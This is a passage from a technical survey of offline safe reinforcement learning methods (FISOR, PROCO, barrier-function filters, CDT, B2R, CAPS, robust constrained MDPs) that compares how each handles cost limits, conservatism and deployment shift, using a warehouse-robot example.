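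FISOR's recovery rule also has a weakness when h takes only two values. Every unavoidable violation counts as 25, so the rule doesn't distinguish a light touch from a crash and mainly delays the violation. Once the robot is in an unsafe state, every action has a value of 25, so the rule doesn't favor actions that end the contact quickly. A measure of severity, such as impact speed, would make the rule favor the gentlest collision.

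FISOR's average cost stayed below the limit on all 26 tasks, where the limit was 10 for Safety Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. But the average rounded to 0.00 on only seven tasks, and on one pushing task it was 8.9 per episode. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to value errors and to the policy visiting states that the data cover poorly.

### Logs without violations

FISOR can learn where violations begin only if its training data contains some. If operators always stop the robot just before it hits something, every recorded h is −1. The backup then gives every state a value of −1, so the learned region has no boundary.

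*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by removing the unsafe data from the logs for 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks. The remaining logs still contained states that were safe but would inevitably lead to a violation. FISOR, trained on these logs, had an average reward of 0.50 but exceeded the cost limit of 10 on every task, with an average cost of 107. Plain imitation had an average cost of 44, although its training data contained no violations. Li and colleagues had found generally low costs after a similar deletion, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the algorithm and the task.

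Their remedy, PROCO, generates the missing violations. A language model turns a written description of the constraint into a program that labels states as unsafe, and is told to make the program stricter than the description. Xue and colleagues check the program against up to 100 real unsafe samples, all of which it should flag. They also check how much of the safe data it flags, and ask for a new version if that share is outside a chosen range. A model of the environment, learned from the logs, then simulates short continuations of recorded situations, and the continuations that end in a violation help train the hazard critic. Where several versions of the environment model disagree, PROCO uses the most dangerous next state they predict.

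The stricter labels matter because simulation errors accumulate. A vehicle 9 m from the stop line at 10 m/s will cross it after about 1.4 seconds of full braking. If the program moves the line 3 m closer, the vehicle crosses it after about 0.7 seconds, so the model has to predict only half as far ahead. However, the vehicle must now stop 3 m short of the real line.

Adding PROCO to FISOR reduced its average cost from 107 to 6 and its average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. The combination met the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks. Xue and colleagues compared the learned region with that of a FISOR version trained on many violations. PROCO almost never accepted a state that this version rejected, so it erred mostly toward caution. Safety was poor without the instruction to be stricter. When all the benchmark's unsafe data were available, adding PROCO still lowered both cost and reward, so its extra caution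 is most useful when violations are scarce.

### Barrier functions and unfamiliar states

A barrier function B(s) is positive in the region where the system should stay and negative in unsafe states. It limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary:

dB/dt ≥ −k · B

Suppose B is the distance to a shelf, the robot controls its speed directly, and k is 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m from the shelf, but at no more than 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. A safety filter applies this condition to any policy by choosing the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. At 4 m, the filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a proposed speed of 1 m/s unchanged.

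Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, train the barrier function B on states labelled safe or unsafe. They also sample random actions at each safe recorded state, predict the resulting states, and lower B there, especially where B is highest. Other terms in the training objective keep B positive at safe recorded states. The filter therefore steers the system away from unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones.

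The experiments compared this conservative filter with one trained without the penalty and with an older method that labels a state as unsafe if an unlikely action leads to it. In a navigation task with camera images, an unfiltered imitation policy reached its goal in 98% of runs and collided in 36%.

| Filter on the imitation policy | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 36% |
| No penalty | 68% | 6% |
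| Conservative | 86% | 0% |
| Unlikely actions labelled unsafe | 96% | 14% |

The older method made the safe region too large here, so the filter allowed too many collisions. In a simpler version without images, it made the region too small, and the imitation policy reached its goal in only 10% of runs. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the recorded paths in this version were so close together that the method labelled states from one safe path as unsafe because of another.

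A filter can also cause the policy shift that makes it unreliable, because each correction may take the system to states the logs do not cover. On a simulated swimming robot, the filter without the penalty raised the average cost of five policies from 1.49 to 2.34 times the limit. The conservative filter lowered the average cost to 0.59 times the limit and reduced the average reward only from 0.32 to 0.30. However, it offers no formal guarantee, and one of the five policies still exceeded the limit. If the region is too small, the condition can rule out every action, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution.

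### A region that depends on the remaining budget

Brahmanage and Kumar apply reachability to the soft constraint. Their algorithm, BCRL, gives the policy a budget δ and permits an action only if the lowest expected cost that can follow it is at most δ. In a deterministic environment, the budget is what remains of the cost limit. Under the warehouse's discounted limit of 2.5, one contact reduces the budget to (2.5 − 1)/0.99 = 1.52.

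Chance complicates this. Suppose an action has no immediate cost but leads with equal probability to a state with a lowest future cost of 0.5 or to one with 3.5. Its expected future cost is 1.98, so a budget of 2.5 permits it. Plain subtraction would leave a budget of 2.53 in both cases, and in the unlucky state no action would qualify. BCRL instead sets the next budget to

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a))/γ

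where V_C and Q_C are the lowest expected future costs from a state and after an action. The new budgets are 1.03 in the lucky state and 4.03 in the unlucky one. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, with exact cost values, every policy that follows this rule meets the limit on average. A robot that has bad luck gets a larger budget, so individual episodes can still go badly.

The rule can also be stricter than the limit requires. Suppose a shortcut in the lucky state would add 1 to the expected future cost there. The total from the start would be about 2.48, within the limit of 2.5, but the shortcut needs a budget of 1.5 in a state that has only 1.03, so the rule forbids it. In small grid worlds with known dynamics, Brahmanage and Kumar found that the resulting loss of reward was small and disappeared as the environment became less random.

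Learned cost values introduce larger errors. Stopping the cost critic's training early led to slightly more violations. Raising the cost estimates shrinks the region, and the effect of doing so differed sharply between tasks. On the running drone, one such change lowered the reward from 0.58 to −0.01 and the cost from 54% of the limit to zero. On the running ball, the same change lowered the reward from 0.20 to 0.01 but raised the cost from 7% to 379% of the limit. One possible reason is that training pairs each recorded step only with budgets at least as large as its estimated cost, so estimates that are too high leave the policy with few examples of how to act on a tight budget.

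BCRL's cost, averaged over three limits, was within the limit on all 38 tasks when its settings were chosen for each task. To check whether the region was too small, Brahmanage and Kumar measured the share of recorded actions it permitted. At a budget of 5, it permitted 99% on a car's pushing task and on one driving task, and 65% on a task where a four-legged robot moves in a circle. But if γ is 0.99, a discounted budget of 5 allows 50 contacts in 1,000 steps, so these percentages are weak evidence about tight limits. In states outside the region, the version of BCRL for known environments takes the action with the lowest expected cost, much as FISOR minimises hazard.

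### Checks that require two networks to agree

Wang and Zhang's monotone viability learning and Keswani and colleagues' latent feasibility guidance (FOCAL), both from November 2026, shrink the region by treating an action as safe only when two networks both predict that it is.

If Wang and Zhang's region is too large, unsafe actions pass the check, and safety depends on how well the policy imitates low-cost trajectories. If it is too small, nearly every action fails, and the method keeps choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. In their test, this lowered reward and raised the actual cost. The method's very low average costs suggest that it errs towards caution, but not so far that nearly every action fails.

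If FOCAL's region is too large, its limit on how far the policy may move from the recorded behaviour offers some protection, but less if the logs contain many violations. If the region is too small, FOCAL earns less reward than it safely could in some states.

### How much reward a hard constraint costs

Zheng and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that a hard constraint inevitably brings severe conservatism. The Constrained Decision Transformer, which uses a soft constraint, met the strict limits on eight of the 26 tasks. On those eight, its average reward was 0.45, compared with 0.48 for FISOR. Its reward was higher than FISOR's on the four tasks that involve running or a speed limit and lower on the four driving tasks.

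Some of FISOR's low rewards come from the algorithm rather than the constraint. When Tabbara and Sibai tested it on the swimming robot, its reward was −0.08 and its cost was 1% of the limit. A policy that imitated safe trajectories, combined with their conservative filter, had a reward of 0.45 and a cost of 3% of the limit. On the hopping robot, FISOR's reward was 0.08 in their tests, whereas FOCAL's was 0.83 with zero cost in the FOCAL paper's tests.

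FISOR and FOCAL both earned almost no reward on the two tasks where a car presses buttons. Imitating all the data earned no more, even though its costs were 4 to 6 times the limit. The highest reward on these tasks in Zheng and colleagues' comparison was 0.23, at 13 times the cost limit. Any safe policy that current methods can learn from the data seems to earn little reward on these tasks.

The driving tasks provide the best evidence that hard constraints substantially reduce reward. FISOR's average reward was 0.36, about the same as FOCAL's, while BCRL earned 0.69 under looser limits of 10, 20 and 40. LSPC, which exceeded the strict limit by about a fifth, also earned much more than FOCAL. Permitting slightly more cost might therefore increase reward considerably, but FISOR has no setting for the cost limit, so a designer who could accept a cost of 10 cannot trade it for more reward.

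## Experiments with policies that take the cost limit as an input

Unlike FISOR, most methods let a designer set the cost limit, but only before training, so an operator who wants a larger safety margin has to train a new policy. A policy that takes the limit as an input avoids this. If the warehouse robot may make 25 contacts per episode but makes 28 when the operator gives the policy a limit of 25, the operator can enter 20 instead. The difference of 5 contacts is an explicit safety margin that the operator can change at any time, but it works only if lowering the input reliably reduces contacts.

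### Predicting actions from a requested outcome

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer to imitate recorded actions. At every step, the input contains the last few states and actions, plus the total reward and total cost of the rest of the episode. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns how operators drove in episodes that ended with, say, 30 parcels and 5 contacts. It has no cost critic, so a wrong cost estimate cannot spread to earlier steps in the logs.

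In use, the operator sets the target outcome, and the robot's results so far are subtracted from it. If the operator asks for 34 parcels and 25 contacts, the remaining request after 10 deliveries and 8 contacts is 24 parcels and 17 contacts. *CORMA* (2026), a newer method for several constraints, describes the same subtraction. After a 26th contact, the remaining cost is −1. This value never occurs in the logs, so the network has to extrapolate when safety matters most.

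Chance causes a more basic problem, because imitating a lucky episode doesn't reproduce its luck. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that with unlimited data this kind of training leads to the policy

π(a|s) = β(a|s) · P(F|s, a) / P(F|s)

Here β is the behaviour policy, and P(F|s, a) is the probability that a recorded episode ends with exactly the requested reward and cost F after action a. Suppose operators brake for half of all parked trolleys and squeeze past the other half, and squeezing past causes a contact 3 times in 10. If the request is for zero contacts and any reward, the conditioned policy squeezes past with probability 0.35/0.85, or 41%, and averages 0.12 contacts per trolley. If the request also specifies a reward that only squeezing past can earn, the policy always squeezes past and averages 0.3 contacts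 per trolley.

Bai and colleagues also bound the gap between the requested and achieved totals. Leaving out a constant, it is at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

where H is the number of steps, ε is the probability that a step has an unusual outcome, and α is the share of recorded episodes that match the request. With 1,000 steps and an ε of one in a million, the bound is 12 if a tenth of the episodes match and 102 if one in 100 does. Asking for fewer contacts therefore weakens the guarantee if the logs contain fewer episodes of that kind.

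### Requests that nobody can satisfy

Suppose the operator asks for 38 parcels and 25 contacts, but the best recorded episode within 25 contacts has 34 parcels and 22 contacts. The network could aim for 38 parcels and exceed the limit, or stay within the limit and deliver fewer. To make it stay within the limit, Liu and colleagues add a relabelled copy of that episode to the data, with the remaining reward raised by 4 and the remaining cost by 3 at every step. The network then learns to respond to the impossible request with the best recorded safe behaviour. Because one lucky episode could distort this, they also filter out outliers.

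Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five Bullet tasks with a limit of 10. It averaged a reward of 0.83 and a cost of 72% of the limit. Without the relabelled copies, the reward was 0.85 but the cost was 154% of the limit. An ordinary decision transformer with an added cost input had a cost of 442% of the limit, so supplying the limit as an input is not enough to keep a policy within it. When they kept the requested cost fixed and raised the requested reward, the full version stayed within the limit, while the cost of the version without copies kept rising until it exceeded the limit.

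### A goal and a boundary

CDT learns to hit both its reward and cost targets, but Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward is a goal to approach, while the cost limit is a boundary. An episode with 5 contacts satisfies a limit of 25, but CDT learns how to act under that limit mainly from episodes with about 25 contacts. Such episodes may be rare, and imitating them leaves no room for error. In a simplified driving example, a policy trained only on cars travelling exactly at the speed limit repeatedly exceeded it, while a policy that also learned from slower cars stayed below it.

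Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), first deletes every trajectory with a cost above κ. It then shifts the remaining cost C_t in each of the others:

C′_t = C_t + (κ − C(τ))

where C(τ) is the trajectory's total cost. With a limit of 25, an episode with 5 contacts now starts at 25 and ends at 20. Every trajectory starts with the same cost target, so only the reward target distinguishes between them. Su and colleagues also tried multiplying the remaining costs instead of shifting them, which sometimes raised reward but caused more violations.

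B2R creates an implicit safety margin whose size depends on the logs. If the episodes with the requested reward have between 10 and 25 contacts and average 17, a policy that imitates them well will average about 17. If they all have 24 or 25, there is almost no margin. The theory doesn't guarantee a margin. The safety theorem assumes that the policy's planned cost is already at least δ/2 below the limit, and its proof only shows that the actual cost is likely to stay below κ + δ/2.

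B2R's cost, averaged over three limits per task, was within the limit on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks. On the driving tasks, its reward was 0.72 and its cost was 62% of the limit, compared with 0.42 and 80% for CDT. When Su and colleagues removed the shift, costs rose on nearly all of the nine tasks they examined, while rewards stayed the same.

On six tasks with strict cost limits of 5 or 10, B2R and FISOR both stayed within the limit, and B2R's average reward was 0.64 against FISOR's 0.46. However, B2R's cost was 98% of the limit on one task and 99% on another.

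### Switching between a fast and a careful policy

Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching (CAPS) keeps the limit out of the neural network. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, with optional compromises in between. At each step, every policy proposes an action, and CAPS keeps those that satisfy

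cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ

Among the actions whose estimated cost is within the limit, CAPS takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest estimated cost. The cost estimate, Q_c, is the predicted future cost if the careful policy takes over after that action.

Suppose squeezing past a trolley and then driving carefully would cause 4 more contacts. Under a limit of 25, the robot may squeeze past if it has made 20 contacts, but not if it has made 22. If the operator sets the limit to 20, the robot has to switch to careful driving after 16 contacts. CAPS can therefore use up most of the permitted cost early and drive carefully for the rest of the episode.

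Chemingui and colleagues prove that, with exact cost values, the expected cost is at most κ + Tε if some policy can meet the limit κ. T is the number of steps, and ε is the largest difference in lowest possible future cost between two states that the same action can lead to. An ε of 0.01 adds 10 contacts over 1,000 steps, so the operator would have to set the limit to 15 to guarantee at most 25. If the same action sometimes causes a contact and sometimes doesn't, ε is about 1 and the bound is useless. Brahmanage and Kumar's budget rule avoids the extra term by raising the budget after an unlucky transition.

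The table gives the number of DSRL tasks, out of 38, on which one set of trained policies met each limit. The higher limit in each pair applies to Safety Gymnasium.

| Requested limit | CAPS | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 or 20 | 28 | 16 |
| 20 or 40 | 33 | 20 |
| 40 or 80 | 33 | 25 |

CAPS counts as safe on 34 tasks in the main comparison, which averages results over the limits in the last three rows, but on only 28 at the strictest of those limits.

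The careful policy may be one reason for the failures at low limits. It shares most of its network with the fast policy, and this sharing improves reward but raises the careful policy's average cost. On one car task, that cost rose from about 10 to about 15, which makes the policy a poor fallback under a limit of 10.

Chemingui and colleagues also tried using off-policy evaluation to estimate each policy's cost. The estimates often put every proposed action over the limit, so the robot kept choosing the most cautious action and earned little reward. Using off-policy evaluation only for reward worked about as well as the original method, because reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly.

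### Critics that know the budget

*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCAC, which makes the remaining budget an input to the critics as well as the policy. CCAC sets the budget of each recorded step to the cost of the rest of that episode. A classifier learns which state-action pairs come from episodes that needed more than a given budget, and training raises the estimated cost of those pairs. An autoencoder generates additional examples. CCAC is similar to CPQ, except that the same action can be acceptable with a budget of 30 and unacceptable with a budget of 10.

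CCAC's labels depend on everything that happens later in the episode, not just on the action. If a reckless operator brakes correctly for a trolley and then makes 30 contacts elsewhere, CCAC labels the braking unsafe for a budget of 25. This could make the policy too cautious.

Guo and colleagues report that CCAC was safer and earned more reward than earlier methods. In later tests by Brahmanage and Kumar, CCAC was unsafe in Safety Gymnasium and far too cautious in driving, so taking the cost limit as an input did not prevent large errors in either direction.

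### Adding cost estimates to sequence prediction

The two methods from 2026 start from CDT and add learned estimates of reward and cost. Bai and colleagues give more weight to trajectories with high reward and low cost, and add a cost penalty adjusted during training like a Lagrange multiplier. They report that a single policy, tested at several cost limits on DSRL, achieved better combinations of reward and cost than earlier methods.

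The Q-learning Penalized Transformer (QPT) of Hu and colleagues also uses its critics while the policy runs, to check candidate actions against the remaining budget. It generates 50 candidates by default, varying the requested reward at random and keeping the requested cost fixed.

On one driving task, using 50 candidates instead of one reduced the cost only from 84% to 81% of the limit. On the hopping robot, the same change lowered the cost from 51% to 45% and raised the reward from 0.69 to 0.88. The cost critic had a larger effect during training. Adding it to imitation on the hopping robot cut the cost from 65% to 22% of the limit, but the reward fell from 0.54 to 0.15. Adding the reward critic as well raised the cost to 51% and the reward to 0.69, which is higher than with imitation alone.

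With a cost limit of 10, QPT's average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, but on 13 of them it was at least 90% of the limit. Hu and colleagues chose the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit in the simulator. This favours configurations with an average cost just below the limit, including some that met it by luck.

The experiments also varied the requested cost. QPT and CDT both stayed within it on three tasks. On two tasks where a robot presses buttons, CDT exceeded it, while QPT stayed within it but earned less reward.

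### Does asking for less deliver less?

Su and colleagues tested this by giving CDT cost limits of 70% to 100% of the real limit. The table shows the achieved cost as a percentage of the real limit, averaged over three limits.

| Task | Asked for 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 40 | 47 | 53 | 55 |
| Car in a circle | 61 | 70 | 76 | 90 |
| Driving, hard road, dense traffic | 40 | 40 | 55 | 65 |
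| Driving, medium road, average traffic | 185 | 197 | 186 | 192 |

On the first three tasks, requesting a lower cost generally reduced the achieved cost, and on the first two it hardly affected reward. On the last task it made almost no difference, and a designer could not tell this from the request. Elsewhere in the same paper, CDT's cost on that task is 75% of the limit. The relationship between requested and achieved cost may therefore depend on the particular trained network, so a designer would need to measure it again after retraining.

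A version of B2R trained for several limits at once incurred lower costs under lower limits on all three tasks tested, but the size of the reduction varied. On a task where a ball moves in a circle, limits of 40, 20 and 10 led to costs of 15.6, 15.2 and 9.0, so halving the limit from 40 to 20 barely changed the cost. On an easy driving task, the same limits led to costs of 28, 22.4 and 4.8, so the policy exceeded the limit of 20 but used less than half of the limit of 10.

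These policies are least reliable when the requested cost is low. On PointButton1, where a simple robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, Hu and colleagues asked CDT for a cost of 10 and got about 72. If CDT's cost were 72 regardless of the request, it would average 2.1 times the limit across limits of 20, 40 and 80. Su and colleagues report an average of 1.7 times the limit, and Chemingui and colleagues report 3.0, which suggests that CDT barely responds to the request on this task.

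An operator can also set a cost limit below every cost in the logs. Suppose the most careful recorded episode has 5 contacts and the operator asks for at most 2. CDT has no episode to imitate or relabel, so it extrapolates without warning. Liu and colleagues tested limits outside the range of the data only at the upper end, where CDT's cost levelled off. Those limits are easier to meet because recorded behaviour already satisfies them. CAPS would fall back on its careful policy, which may still make more than 2 contacts. B2R would delete all its training data, so the designer would notice the problem.

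B2R can become less safe when the dataset has few safe trajectories, even if it still has some. With a limit of 10, its cost on the ball-in-a-circle task was 0.59 times the limit with all of the safe trajectories and 2.5 times the limit with only 5% of them. A stricter limit also leaves fewer safe trajectories, so lowering the limit could raise the cost.

### Choosing what to ask for

An operator who can run trials can measure how the actual cost varies with the requested limit, and use the results to choose which limit to request. Suppose the warehouse robot drives 400 episodes at each of five requested limits, stops after its 100th contact in an episode, and has a standard deviation of 10 contacts per episode.

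| Requested contacts | Average achieved | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29 | 33 |
| 20 | 23 | 32 |
| 15 | 18 | 31 |
| 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 14 | 30 |

With a request of 20, the measured average of 23 is below the limit of 25, but it comes from a finite sample. For 95% confidence across all five requests, the empirical Bernstein margin is 4.7, so the measured average has to be 20.3 or less. The operator should therefore request 15, which gives the most parcels among the requests that meet this condition. Of the 10 contacts between this request and the limit, 3 account for the policy's overshoot and 7 remain as a margin.

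These trials cause 39,600 contacts, including 11,600 at a request that breaks the limit. Testing requests in increasing order and stopping at the first failure avoids that request. It also needs no correction for multiple tests, so the margin is 3.5 and averages up to 21.5 pass. The request of 20 fails, so the operator stops there and again chooses 15.

With only the old logs, the costs in the table would have to come from off-policy evaluation. Even with importance weights of at most 5, as assumed earlier, a request would pass only if its estimated cost were 8.8 or less. If the estimates matched the table, every request would fail, although at least three are safe.

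## When the world differs from the one the data came from

Testing a finished policy measures its cost only in the building where it is tested. Suppose someone polishes the warehouse floor a month later, and every policy now makes 5 more contacts per episode. If the designer sized the margin with Hoeffding's inequality from 400 test episodes and aimed for 18.9 contacts, the robot now makes 23.9 and stays within the limit of 25. With 40,000 test episodes, the designer would have needed a margin of only 0.6 and aimed for 24.4 contacts, so the robot would now make 29.4 and exceed the limit.

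The sampling margin protected the first robot by accident. It covers the error in an estimated average, so it shrinks as data accumulate, but recording more episodes on the old floor doesn't reduce the effect of the polish. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) lets the margin decay during online training, so it assumes that rewards, costs and limits come from fixed distributions.

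Maximising reward also removes any safety margin that the designer doesn't reserve. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, proved that if some unsafe policy earns more reward than the best safe one, the best safe policy's cost is exactly the limit, κ. If its cost were lower, the robot could follow the unsafe policy in a small share of episodes, earn more and still meet the limit. Any change that raises the best safe policy's cost therefore breaks the limit.

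### How a small change adds up

Suppose the environment changes but the policy stays the same, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let p be the largest share of probability that the change moves to different next states after any one step, and let D be the largest resulting change in expected discounted cost from any starting state.

The future cost of two states can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so moving a share p of the probability changes the expected future cost by at most p/(1 − γ). Whatever the next state is, its own future cost has also changed, by at most D. Discounting both effects by one step gives

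D ≤ γp/(1 − γ) + γD, so D ≤ γp/(1 − γ)²

This result is called the simulation lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which the change can act, and the other from how long its effects can last.

For example, suppose the robot can now slide into a gap between two shelves, where it stays wedged and every step costs 1. With γ = 0.99, being wedged costs 100 in total. On the old floor this never happened and the policy's cost was zero. On the polished floor the chance is 0.5% per step, so the new cost C satisfies

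C = γ(p · 100 + (1 − p) · C)

The solution is 0.495/0.01495, or about 33, which is 13 times the discounted limit of 2.5.

The lemma gives 49.5 for this case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain the gap: the usual proof lets a fresh share p go astray at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. They track how much the two worlds still overlap instead. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − p)ᵗ, or 37% after 200 steps in the example. Their bound is

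D ≤ γp / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p)))

and the wedged robot reaches it exactly. The table adds a milder case, in which the robot frees itself after one step.

| New chance per step | Simulation lemma | Robot stays wedged | Robot frees itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 33.1 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 198, above the maximum of 100 | 66.4 | 1.9 |

Most of the damage comes from lasting consequences, such as getting stuck. An explicit margin of 5 contacts per episode, or 0.5 in discounted cost, roughly covers a new 0.5% chance per step of a brief contact, but it covers a new chance of getting stuck only up to about 0.005% per step.

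The change also affects the result only if it occurs where the robot goes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the difference as a sum of one-step errors, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action, so floor polish in an aisle that the robot never enters adds nothing to the sum.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma with separate terms for the model's error and for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. More logs from the old floor make the model match that floor more closely, so its error on the new floor approaches the difference between the two floors.

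### Planning for a set of possible worlds

A robust constrained Markov decision process replaces the single environment with an uncertainty set U of possible ones. The designer picks a policy, and an imagined adversary then picks the environment:

maximise min over P in U of reward(π, P) subject to max over P in U of cost(π, P) ≤ κ

The minimum and the maximum can fall on different environments. In the table, each entry gives parcels, then contacts per episode.

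| Policy | Old floor | Polished floor | Twice as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 34 / 25 | 33 / 38 | 27 / 29 |
| Moderate | 32 / 15 | 31 / 23 | 26 / 19 |
| Careful | 30 / 5 | 29 / 9 | 24 / 8 |

Crowds reduce deliveries most because they slow the robot, but the polished floor causes the most contacts. An algorithm that counted contacts only in the crowded building would estimate 19 for the moderate policy and miss the 23 on the polished floor.

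The moderate policy solves the robust problem. It makes 15 contacts on the old floor, which leaves a margin of 10 there, though the designer didn't set that margin directly. A larger set of floors produces a larger margin. If the designer adds a wet floor on which even the careful policy makes 27 contacts, no policy qualifies, so the problem is infeasible.

A set that includes every conceivable change has this effect even when the changes are small. Suppose the adversary may move 0.5% of the probability at each step to any state, including the gap between the shelves. Every policy, even one that stands still, then has a worst-case cost of at least 33. A policy can meet the limit of 2.5 only if the adversary may move at most about one part in 3,900. A useful set therefore has to describe plausible changes, such as a range of friction values, and logs from one floor don't contain that range.

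To compute the worst case, most algorithms change the Bellman backup:

Q_c(s, a) ← c + γ · max over P in U of E_P[V_c(s′)]

The calculation assumes that the adversary can choose a new environment for every state and action, so the floor could be slippery only when the robot brakes. This assumption makes the calculation manageable but can overstate the cost, which adds a further implicit safety margin.

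The Lagrange multiplier also loses part of its justification. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adjusts λ according to the worst-case cost, but *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) objects that such methods assume strong duality, which generally fails here. Strong duality means that penalizing cost with the right λ gives the same best reward as enforcing the limit. The usual proof replaces a mixture of two policies with a single policy that visits each state as often as the mixture does. Visit frequencies depend on the environment, so a policy that matches the mixture on the old floor may not match it on the polished one.

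### Tests of policies trained online

The most direct experiments on cost limits in changed environments use policies that learned by trial and error in a simulator. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) used six tasks in which a cart balances a pole or a robot walks. The robust policies were trained with three altered simulators, for example with different pole masses or leg lengths, and tested on nine or ten others. During training, the policy acted only in the unaltered simulator. At each step, the altered simulators calculated where the same action would have led, and the critics used the worst outcome.

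The table gives average results over the unseen alterations for two base algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. Overshoot is how far the average cost exceeded the limit, or zero if it didn't.

| Worst case used for | D4PG reward | D4PG overshoot | DMPO reward | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

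Preparing for the worst reward hardly reduced violations, which fits the argument that reward and cost have different worst cases. Preparing for the worst cost nearly halved them without lowering the reward in the altered environments. But an overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limits, which were 0.115 on the pole tasks and 0.1 on the two-legged walker. On one walking task with altered thigh lengths, the robust policies kept costs far below the limit. Using three sample environments therefore gave a margin that was too small on average and too large on at least one task.

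Liu and colleagues disturbed the robot's observations rather than its environment. An adversary could shift each reading by a small, bounded amount to raise either the cost or the reward. On a task where a car runs between two boundaries, a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 0.16 without interference and 184 under either attack. Its reward rose from 561 to 625, so an operator who watched only the reward would have seen an improvement.

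A tighter cost limit could hardly have prevented this, because the policy's cost was already almost zero. The robot needed to react less sharply to small changes in its readings. Training with random noise didn't achieve that, and the cost under attack stayed at 184. Training against the adversaries kept it at 0.04 or less but lowered the reward without interference by about a tenth. On a task where the car drives in a circle, the same training lowered the reward by about 40%, and the cost under attack was 1.4 to 9.0, compared with 39 to 89 for the ordinary policy. These are worst-case disturbances, and an ordinary faulty sensor would usually do less harm.

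Domain randomisation, a common way to prepare robots for the real world, varies the simulator's physical settings during training and limits the average cost across those settings. Suppose a policy makes 10, 20 and 42 contacts on three simulated floors. Its average of 24 meets a limit of 25, but the policy will break that limit if the real floor resembles the third. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the cost of each step, proportional to how much the next state varies across the simulated environments. The penalty acts as an implicit safety margin, which is largest for manoeuvres whose outcome depends on the floor.

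As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a four-legged robot (ten trials). SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines, while domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. On the car, SPiDR's more cautious policy also earned more reward, because the faster policy from domain randomisation overshot its target. SPiDR's guarantee requires the penalty to exceed the true mismatch, which nobody can measure in advance, and some policy to meet the limit with the penalty included. If no policy can, As and colleagues see only two remedies, a better simulator or safe learning on the real machine.

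A later comparison also found that a method can perform well and still violate safety constraints. In *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered physical conditions. Domain randomisation matched SPiDR's 99.6% performance, but it kept the arm's joints within the cost budget in none of the episodes, compared with 84% for SPiDR.

Changes in a population have a similar effect. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight constrained algorithms on simulated diabetes patients and tested them on unseen patients, across three treatment settings and three age groups. Policies that met the constraints in training often violated safety requirements on the new patients. The simulated patients differed in ways the policies could not observe directly, such as insulin sensitivity.

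Kwon and colleagues then added a shield with its own margin. A model that adapts to the patient's recent readings predicts blood sugar after each of several likely actions, and the shield discourages actions whose predicted result is below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the official threshold for low blood sugar. The shield increased the better algorithms' time in the target range by 13–14%. However, it stops checking predictions between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made it intervene repeatedly, so the original policy acts alone in part of the range that the margin is meant to protect.

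### The evidence on offline-trained policies is thin

The DSRL benchmark runs each policy in the simulator that produced its data, so its scores don't measure the effect of deployment shift. The tests with thinned or corrupted logs changed only the data and kept the same environment.

*RobustRLlib* covers 273 altered conditions, the widest range in recent work, but both of its methods with a cost limit learned online. Its offline methods had no cost limit, and most of those designed to be robust scored about the same as the ordinary algorithms they were built on. When several changes occurred at once, the strongest of them lost more than half its reward score. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets contain few examples of the changed conditions and that the conservative updates used to counter overestimated values may limit how much robust training can help.

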